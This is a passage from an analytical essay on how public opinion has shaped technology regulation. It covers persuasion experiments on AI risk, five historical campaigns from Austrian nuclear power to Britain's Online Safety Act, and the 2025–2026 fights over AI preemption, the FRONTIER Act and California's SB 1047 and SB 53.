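The scores only rank the harms, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would join a campaign. Extinction came last here too, which makes the American result more believable, since the trial used a different method in a different country. The two studies got different results for jobs, but Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental theme, so jobs had less competition. The news also seems to have affected answers. More of the participants' written comments expressed anger about children's safety at the height of a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok.

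By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants (at least 867 people) had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total combines people who read about different kinds of harm. It doesn't show how many would have signed without reading anything, and that number could be large because most people in the country already favour regulation.

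In its funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The lab also takes money from the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. These climate ties don't make the high score for environmental harm wrong. Random assignment guards against many kinds of bias, but it doesn't prevent one text from being better written than another, so a repeat by researchers with no link to either cause would be useful.

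### From belief to action

The strongest evidence is for changes in belief. Hoes and Gilardi used large samples and a control group, and twice found a similar, small effect on what people think AI could do. They describe no later survey of the same people, and none of the AI experiments above shows what participants thought a month afterwards. The change could fade, like the effect of a television advert, or last, like the effect of the Miami conversations.

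Nobody in these studies had to rank AI against another issue after hearing a message. At the Harvard event, the share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people did not have to give anything up to agree. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages about AI, so their results can't show whether any of those messages would lead people to rank AI above the cost of living.

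Researchers could measure how highly people prioritise an issue by asking them to give something up for it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations with chatbots on eight issues. Participants could sign a petition or give away part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4. They could also click up to 100 times to earn 3p a click for an organisation. In a second study, participants could direct 25p to the organisation behind the petition, to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to neither. This choice reveals something about priorities because money given to one can't go to the other.

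A similar test for AI risk could give one group a message about extinction, another a message about jobs and a third no message, then offer all three the same choice a month later. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier, since the form is already on the screen and signing takes only a few seconds.

The difference matters for the earlier example of 1,000 voters, which assumed that 2% of newly persuaded people would become issue voters. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a petition, but people who sign may still base their vote on the economy. If only one signer in 20 would change their vote over AI, about 1.3% of participants would become issue voters, less than the 2% assumed in the example.

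## How did public opinion shape the regulation of earlier technologies?

Earlier disputes over technology are better evidence of whether public action changes laws than petitions signed during experiments, which show only that people were willing to act. In the five disputes below, large poll majorities achieved little unless they had an institution to work through, such as a referendum, a supermarket or a ballot deadline. The campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons drew the biggest crowd but got the weakest result from its legislature.

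### Nuclear power in Austria

Austria's main parties, trade unions and employers agreed on nuclear power in the 1960s, and the public went along with them. In the early 1970s, more than half of the people living near the planned plant at Zwentendorf supported it and over 30% were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. The first protest rally there, in 1970, drew about 200 people.

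Opposition grew faster in Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, where people objected to a planned Swiss plant a few kilometres over the border. The region's largest newspaper backed them, and about 20,000 people joined a demonstration. In 1976, mothers from Vorarlberg held a hunger strike outside the chancellor's office in Vienna, according to the Zwentendorf nuclear plant's website.

By then local groups had formed a national organisation, and the government accidentally helped it grow. Officials assumed that people opposed nuclear power because they knew too little about it, so from autumn 1976 they held public debates around the country. They expected an undecided audience, but opponents filled the halls and the national media reported the arguments. Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998) cites estimates of 500,000 people in the movement at its peak, or about one Austrian in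 fifteen. Many of them can't have been very active, since a national rally in June 1977 attracted only several thousand.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Socialist, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant. In summer 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks, arguing that safety questions remained open. Taus also hoped to make nuclear power an election issue, as the Swedish opposition had done successfully in 1976. Kreisky, who had previously rejected the idea of a referendum, then called one with a binding result (Martinovsky 2012, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*).

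On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening a nuclear power station by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%. Polls had predicted a clear majority in favour. The station had cost $425 million, according to The Press' *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978), and would have opened if 15,035 opponents had voted the other way.

The margin was so small that almost any group, including undecided voters, could have decided the result, but the available evidence concerns people who did not vote. Turnout was 64%, and Bayer points out that many people abstained in districts where the People's Party was strong. The party had told its supporters to follow their conscience, so supporters who favoured nuclear power had no instruction to vote for it.

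PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, written by an anti-nuclear campaigner, argues that abstention hurt the anti-nuclear side more. It cites a 1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote in a second referendum supported it. The pollsters thought that many Socialists who disliked nuclear power would rather stay at home than vote against their party. The survey asked about a hypothetical vote two years later, so it can't disprove Bayer's reading of 1978. Both may be partly right, because voters on either side had a reason to abstain if their opinion conflicted with their party loyalty.

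The evidence that the early campaign changed minds is stronger for Vorarlberg, where 84.4% voted against the plant. The province had roughly 300,000 inhabitants, so its lead of almost 69 points amounted to far more votes than the national margin of 30,068, and without Vorarlberg the plant would have opened. But Bayer also finds that farming regions and places near nuclear sites in Austria or abroad were generally more opposed, so the campaign does not explain all of Vorarlberg's opposition.

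Researchers disagree about how much the movement mattered. Campbell (1998), in *Der politische Paradigmenbruch in Österreich*, describes the vote as a breakthrough for citizens acting against a political elite. Bayer thinks the parties' quarrel decided it. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, likewise describes the campaign turning into a contest between government and opposition. These accounts are compatible if the movement made the plant prominent enough for the parties to fight over, and their fight then gave the public a vote. Bayer accepts that the movement made the plant prominent in this way. It is also hard to deny that the parties' fight led to the vote, since Kreisky had resisted a referendum while he still hoped for a deal.

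Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum. According to *1974–1978*, published by the House of Austrian History, this made People's Party members campaign harder against the plant. He lost but stayed, and six months later his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever. Many Austrians evidently rejected the plant but still wanted him as chancellor. They could express both views only because the referendum separated the two questions.

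Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power in December 1978. Bayer reports that opinion then moved towards opening the plant, though a small majority still opposed it in the 1980 survey. The ban survived because both large parties had said that only another referendum could reverse it, and an attempt to call one failed in 1985. The first referendum's majority of less than one percentage point therefore kept the plant closed for more than seven years. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 then made the decision popular, and Stockinger (1998) puts opposition to nuclear energy since then at 85% to 90%.

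### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached European and American shops at about the same time. Scientists had altered the crops' DNA so that they could, for example, survive a weedkiller. In 1996 Greenpeace activists protested as the first cargoes of American GM soya arrived in European ports. Europeans had reason to distrust assurances about food. The British government had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999.

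Few people took part in the most visible protests. In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists, including the director of its British branch, began cutting down a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Far more people could take part by avoiding GM food when they shopped. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and its large competitors had followed by the end of 1999.

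Supermarkets responded to preferences that most voters would never have acted on at an election. Suppose a shop makes 5p profit on a loaf of bread, and using GM soya flour saves it 0.01p a loaf. If one customer in 100 buys bread elsewhere because of the flour, the shop loses an average of 0.05p a loaf, five times what it saves. That customer gives up almost nothing by switching, and the shop loses money even if the other 99 have no opinion. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro attribute much of the European campaign's success to the structure of the food industry, in which powerful retailers had their own brands to protect.

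In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Approval by the member governments required 62 of 87 weighted votes, and the other countries held only 57. The European Commission could still approve a crop when governments were deadlocked, and had done so for a type of maize in January 1997 despite widespread objections, but it stopped using that power after 1998. The EU approved no new GM crop or food under this procedure between October 1998 and May 2004.

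This was a de facto moratorium, since no law required approvals to stop. In 2003 the EU adopted the rules that the five governments had wanted, including a label on any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. By then European retailers had little interest in stocking GM food.

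The US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 to treat most genetically modified (GM) foods like any other food. American farmers planted weedkiller-resistant soybeans on 17% of the country's soybean land in 1997 and 68% in 2001. But in a 2001 ABC News poll, 93% of respondents wanted the government to require labels on GM food.

That majority did not hold when Californians voted on compulsory labels for GM food in 2012. Polls in September showed more than 60% in favour, but opponents, mostly food and seed companies, spent about $46 million, five times as much as supporters, and the measure lost by 51% to 49%. Vermont then passed its own labelling law. In 2016 Congress overrode it with a national standard that let companies disclose GM ingredients through a scannable code. Food companies had opposed national rules for years, but they preferred one mild federal law to stricter laws in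 several states.

The transatlantic comparison does not isolate the effect of public opinion, because the United States had no mad cow crisis of its own in the 1990s and its farmers had more to gain from the new seeds. Still, nearly all Americans wanted labels and did not get strong ones, while a smaller majority in Europe stopped approvals because campaigners there could work through supermarkets and five national governments.

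### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough for campaigners to put to town meetings. Voters in parts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze that November, and more than 150 Vermont towns did so in March 1982. On 12 June about a million people filled New York's Central Park and the surrounding streets, the largest political demonstration in American history at the time. Later that year ten states voted on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it.

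National polls usually found more than 70% in favour of a nuclear freeze. But support dropped steeply when pollsters described a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead or allow it to cheat undetected. Most people supported a freeze under certain conditions, and the president told them those conditions did not exist.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After that autumn's elections strengthened the Democrats, it passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. By then opponents had weakened the text with amendments, including one that would end a freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set time. Even the original text would only have told the president to seek an agreement. Later that May the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and some members voted for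 both measures. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

The campaign may have had more effect on President Reagan than on Congress. He entered office in 1981 hostile to existing arms control treaties. In May 1982, a month before the Central Park rally, he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles, and talks began in June. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about why his approach changed.

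Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) credits the nuclear freeze movement with helping to bring the Reagan administration to the negotiating table. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons programme and to the president's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also concludes that public pressure helped to bring the administration into talks.

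Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of war. In November 1983, some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations for a real attack, and reports of their alarm disturbed Reagan. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for decades. Others credit the military build-up, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985.

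The dates help to separate these explanations. Reagan made his 1982 offer when the movement was at its strongest, before Able Archer and before Gorbachev, so public pressure is a plausible reason for its timing. Opening talks is also an easy way for a president to calm protesters. The 1987 treaty, however, came four years after the campaign had begun to fade, and it depended on Soviet concessions that American protests could not have secured.

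Electoral pressure on Reagan was probably weaker than McFarlane feared. In 1984 Reagan won 59% of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze. If 70% of voters favoured a freeze, then at least 29% of all voters, or about four in ten of the freeze's supporters, still chose Reagan.

### California's privacy law

In California, a few people changed the law much faster without a mass movement. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, became worried about how much personal data technology companies collected. He drafted a privacy ballot measure with Rick Arney, who worked in finance, and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA officer, and they filed it in autumn 2017. Mactaggart spent more than $3 million, mainly on collecting signatures, and the campaign submitted about 629,000, well above the 366,000 it needed.

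Google, Facebook, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing the measure and could have spent far more. Then in March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook withdrew from the committee the next month. In the campaign's own polling, about 80% supported the measure. With a lead that large, the companies had a serious chance of losing, even though the early lead for GM labels had disappeared by election day.

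Losing would also have been hard to undo. The measure would have required a 70% vote in each house to amend it, while amending an ordinary law takes a simple majority. California lets sponsors withdraw a measure until shortly before the ballot is printed, and in 2018 the deadline was 28 June. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed an acceptable law by then. Legislators published a new text on 21 June. Both houses passed it unanimously on the 28th, and the governor signed it that afternoon.

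The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. In exchange, the companies won a provision that lets people sue under the act only over certain data breaches. Most Californians had never heard of the bill and nobody asked them to write to a legislator, but they still influenced it because everyone involved could guess how they would vote.

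Mactaggart returned in 2020 with a second measure that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it, and 56% of voters approved it. About twenty states have since passed broad privacy laws. Most of these are closer to Virginia's milder 2021 law than to California's, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict for legislatures that faced no ballot measure. Only about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot, as Mactaggart did, and the federal government has no such procedure.

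### Britain's Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. Her family later found that social media sites had shown her a lot of material about self-harm and suicide. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped to kill her. The story led to meetings with ministers and, within weeks, a change in Instagram's rules.

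The children's charity NSPCC was already campaigning for a law on internet safety when the government promised one in May 2018. Russell and other parents later made the subject harder to drop. Ministers published their plans in April 2019, a draft bill in 2021 and the bill itself in March 2022. That September a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to Molly's death in more than a minimal way. An official finding about a particular child was much harder for companies to dispute than a survey of teenagers' habits.

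Several bereaved parents formed a group, Bereaved Families for Online Safety, and lobbied for changes to the UK's Online Safety Bill. They were few, but almost no legislator would refuse to meet them. In 2023 they won a provision that helps coroners obtain a dead child's data from technology companies. That January the government had also accepted criminal penalties for some senior managers, after nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel.

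The government's changes to the bill give some idea of the families' influence. The original text would have made large platforms deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped this requirement in November 2022 after critics objected that it would restrict free speech, but they kept and strengthened the duties to protect children. Bereaved parents had backed those duties, while no comparable group had backed the requirement for adults. The free speech objection was also weaker where children were concerned, so the families' influence doesn't fully explain the difference.

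The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and platforms had to start protecting children from harmful content in July 2025. Many sites introduced age checks, which users soon learned to evade. More than half a million people signed a petition for repeal. Wikipedia's owner challenged some of the rules in court, and the party Reform UK promised to abolish the act. In a YouGov poll taken days after the age checks began, 69% of British adults supported the checks, although most doubted they would work.

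The petitioners, less than 1% of the population, were the committed minority on the other side, and the government refused them. Public support for the law probably helped, but the refusal is weak evidence of the public's influence, because repeal would have needed a new act and a government willing to find time for it. Ministers' later decision to expand the law is stronger evidence, because they could have left it alone. In 2026 they extended it to AI chatbots and took a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online service.

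### The five cases compared

The times below run from the first organised campaign, or the first public appeal by the people named, to the main decision.

| Case | State of opinion | Committed group and its methods | What turned pressure into policy | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | Support in the early 1970s, an almost even split by 1978 | Up to 500,000 by one estimate; rallies, hunger strike, disrupted debates | Split between the parties, then a binding referendum | 8 years | Plant never opened; national ban |
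| GM crops, EU | Falling support, strong distrust of food regulators | Environmental groups; port protests, crop destruction, pressure on shops | Supermarkets, then five governments with enough votes to block | 3 years to the moratorium, 7 to new rules | Approvals stopped until 2004; labelling and tracing |
| Nuclear freeze, US | Over 70% in favour, subject to conditions | About a million at one rally; town meetings, state ballots | House vote after the 1982 elections | 3 years | Weakened House resolution, which the Senate rejected |
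| Privacy, California | About 80% in favour in the campaign's own poll | Three main organisers; paid signature gathering | Deadline for withdrawing a ballot measure | Under 1 year | Privacy rights, with limits on lawsuits |
| Online safety, Britain | Broad support for protecting children | A few bereaved families and children's charities; media interviews, lobbying | Inquest, and a government that already planned a law | Nearly 5 years | Duties on platforms, with large fines |

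The size of a committed group is a poor predictor of whether it succeeds. Three people obtained a detailed law in California, but a million supporters of a nuclear freeze in New York did not obtain a binding one. California's organisers could put their question to voters who cared only slightly about it, as Austria's opponents of nuclear power eventually did. Freeze campaigners also won state ballots, but states cannot negotiate with Moscow, so those results were only advice to Congress and the president.

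People with weak opinions therefore had the most influence where they could act on those opinions with little effort, by marking a ballot paper or buying a different loaf. They had the least influence where they would have had to vote against a president they otherwise liked. Committed people mattered in every case, but often by giving everyone else a chance to influence the outcome.

### Why famous campaigns are a misleading sample

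People remember campaigns that won or became very large and forget the many that did neither. This selection problem makes campaigning look easier than it is, and it can also reverse the apparent effect of a tactic.

Suppose that 1,000 groups campaign about new technologies and half of them hold big rallies. Suppose also that rallies make no difference, so 25 groups in each half succeed. Historians write about all 50 winners and about the 25 losers with the largest rallies, because those rallies were memorable.

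| | Campaigns with rallies | Campaigns without rallies |
|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 25 of 500 succeed (5%) | 25 of 500 succeed (5%) |
| Campaigns in the history books | 25 of 50 succeed (50%) | 25 of 25 succeed (100%) |

A reader of those books would wrongly conclude that most campaigns succeed and that rallies halve their chances. The freeze and the California law fit this pattern well. The freeze is famous for its size and the California law for its success, while a small privacy campaign that failed would not be in the table. Comparing the two shows that a rally is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it doesn't show whether rallies help.

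The same problem affects advice drawn from successful movements. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence by a member of the Social Change Lab, lists five ingredients that movements need. One is a trigger event, which, according to the article, amplifies an existing movement more than it creates a new one. That may be true, but the examples are famous movements such as Black Lives Matter, and few people would remember a group that had all five ingredients and still failed. All five cases above had a committed core, but so does almost every campaign, including those that fail, because somebody has to start it.

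Comparing places where the same campaign faced different institutions reduces the problem, as with GM food on the two sides of the Atlantic. Bayer discusses a larger attempt by Felix Kolb, who compared anti-nuclear movements in several wealthy democracies and separated getting an issue onto the political agenda from changing policy. The freeze got its issue onto the agenda but mostly failed to change policy. Bayer warns that even Kolb's method may give the Austrian movement too much credit, because a quarrel between two parties is hard to quantify.

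A better study would choose its campaigns before anyone knew how they ended, much as Burstein chose policy proposals at random. California's record of every ballot measure that citizens file could provide the list, including the majority that never get enough signatures to reach the voters.

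## Who moved AI legislation in 2025 and 2026?

Organised groups and a few well-placed officials decided most of the main fights over AI law in 2025 and 2026, and companies often shaped the text of the laws that passed. Polls showed support for regulation both where laws passed and where they failed, so majority opinion alone cannot explain the different results.

### How the moratorium lost

The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The margin is misleading, because the moratorium still seemed to have enough votes to pass on the morning before the vote. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans added it to the bill in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate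 Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

State officials were among the first to object. On 16 May, two days after a House committee approved the text, about 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, 2025). Civil rights and consumer groups sent a letter on 19 May (NCLC, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, announced a coalition of 77 organisations.

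Few voters can have known about the moratorium at this stage. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill when it passed the House on 22 May, admitted on 3 June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium intact. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition grew mainly after the House vote.

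In June, objections to the moratorium became harder for Republican senators to dismiss. A letter from 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, opposed it (Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*). The industry was divided as well. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attacked the moratorium in The New York Times. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reports that the White House was annoyed with the company. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, many from states with AI laws at risk, asked for the moratorium to be removed, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025).

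A Senate rule bars budget bills from including provisions that are mainly about something else, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. This gave opponents another argument. Only $500 million of the money was new funding for AI, but advocates warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that Cruz's change backfired. Senators from rural states could now oppose the moratorium to protect broadband funding, even if they had no view on AI.

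On Sunday 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic, made a deal with Cruz. The ban would last five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

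The same Monday, the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators. Davis told Nguyen, for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. If all the contacts went to the Senate's 53 Republicans, each office received about 170 in a day. The callers were roughly one in 90,000 American adults. Common Sense Media had earlier announced a larger effort in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, but 60,000 people are still only about 0.02% of adults.

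Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. Republican staff and technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit, while her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI and two advocacy groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The calls and the legal analysis reached her office on the same day, so nobody outside it can say which mattered more. The analysis may have given her a reason to change her mind, while the calls pushed her to do it quickly.

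Four Republican senators decided the vote. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined 47 Democrats to make 50 votes for removing the moratorium, and Susan Collins made it 51. Trump, whom Davis had urged to stay neutral, made no public statement overnight. The other Republicans then had little reason to defend a provision that was about to lose, so the last 48 votes for removal are weak evidence of what those senators thought of AI. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal, but he may not have supported the moratorium. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports that he was opposing every amendment on principle.

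Fear of an AI catastrophe had little to do with the result, as *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* points out. Transformer guesses that a moratorium that blocked only laws on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports the guess, because she accepted the deal for as long as she believed it protected children and musicians. AI safety groups helped by supplying legal expertise, but the coalition that won had other priorities.

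### What the polls on preemption asked

The sponsors of all three main polls had a position on the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, had criticised it, and Common Sense Media had too. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted a single national policy. The figures come from the institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) and TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

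| Sponsor, pollster and sample | What voters chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov, 763 voters | Supporting or opposing a law to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favour, 27% not sure |
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights, 1,022 voters | Supporting or opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
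| TechNet, Morning Consult, 2,065 voters | One national AI development policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |

TechNet's poll did not let voters answer "not sure". Voters then read statements about how a "patchwork" of state laws might hurt small companies and help China. When TechNet repeated the question, support for the national option rose to 76%. Common Sense Media also used a leading statement, that AI's advances are exciting but risky and that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines".

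The results do not necessarily conflict, because a voter could want one national policy eventually and still oppose voiding state laws before Congress had written it. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

Most Republican senators were still prepared to pass the moratorium weeks after these polls were published, so the polls did not decide the vote. They may have made the moratorium harder to defend. Republicans in the Common Sense Media poll opposed it by 50% to 31%, so a Republican senator could expect few supporters at home to be grateful for it.

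### Preemption by other means

Late in 2025 the White House asked Congress to put preemption into the annual defence bill. This time Trump publicly backed the idea, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The same kinds of officials objected. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) describes the attorneys general's letter of 25 November. Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* reports criticism from the Republican governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* found that voters opposed the plan by about the same margin as in June.

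The December attempt to include preemption in the defence bill failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. Trump had openly supported it, so his silence in July may have mattered less than Davis believed. But his support was less useful in December, because the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate and the July budget bill did not.

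On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president cannot repeal state laws. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comment on its view that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

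The administration could still make state laws harder to pass or defend. For instance, Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah failed after the White House letter. In June 2026 he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and Keith reports that he plans to bring the bill back. His win suggests that Republicans can defy the White House on AI without ending their careers, though it doesn't prove that Utah Republicans cared about AI.

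### The FRONTIER Act

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, predicted in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that the coalition would find it harder to agree on what it wanted than on what it opposed. The next federal bill tested this prediction. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set national safety duties for the largest developers and, for three years, blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models.

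*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, the consumer group Public Knowledge, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised its preemption of some state laws. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

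Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the frontier safety part, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan's office credited seven weeks of feedback for the bill's narrower preemption. Public Knowledge had criticised the draft but supported the bill after the sponsors changed the part it had objected to, which is fairly good evidence that organised groups shaped the text.

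The new version still limited what states could require of developers, but let states protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. In another statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

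Other clauses have attracted less attention. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could order a developer to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. That limit could matter a great deal in an emergency, but no poll has asked about it. Under Culpepper's account of quiet politics, experts and companies would have the most influence over this kind of detail.

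Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The outline came 16 days after Democrats won control of the next House, where Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to pass a bill. This could explain its timing, though state lawmakers had been asking for the same change since June. Voters may have influenced the outline by changing which party controls the House, but they did not vote on whether to have a federal minimum or a federal maximum.

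### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on catastrophic AI risks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed Wiener's SB 53 on the same subject. The bills differed mainly in what they required of developers and in the consequences for not complying.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
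|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, under a written safety plan | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
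| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most polls had found support for SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, ran three in California in the summer of 2024 and found between 59% and 70% in favour. It told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. It warned respondents of large fines on small start-ups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The gap of at least 31 points in support suggests that many Californians had no opinion of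 the bill until a pollster described it to them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did prominent investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might". Newsom said he vetoed the bill because a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". Lovely quotes and rejects this argument in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. A bill with lighter duties for the same models passed a year later, which makes it hard to believe that SB 1047's narrow coverage was Newsom's only objection.

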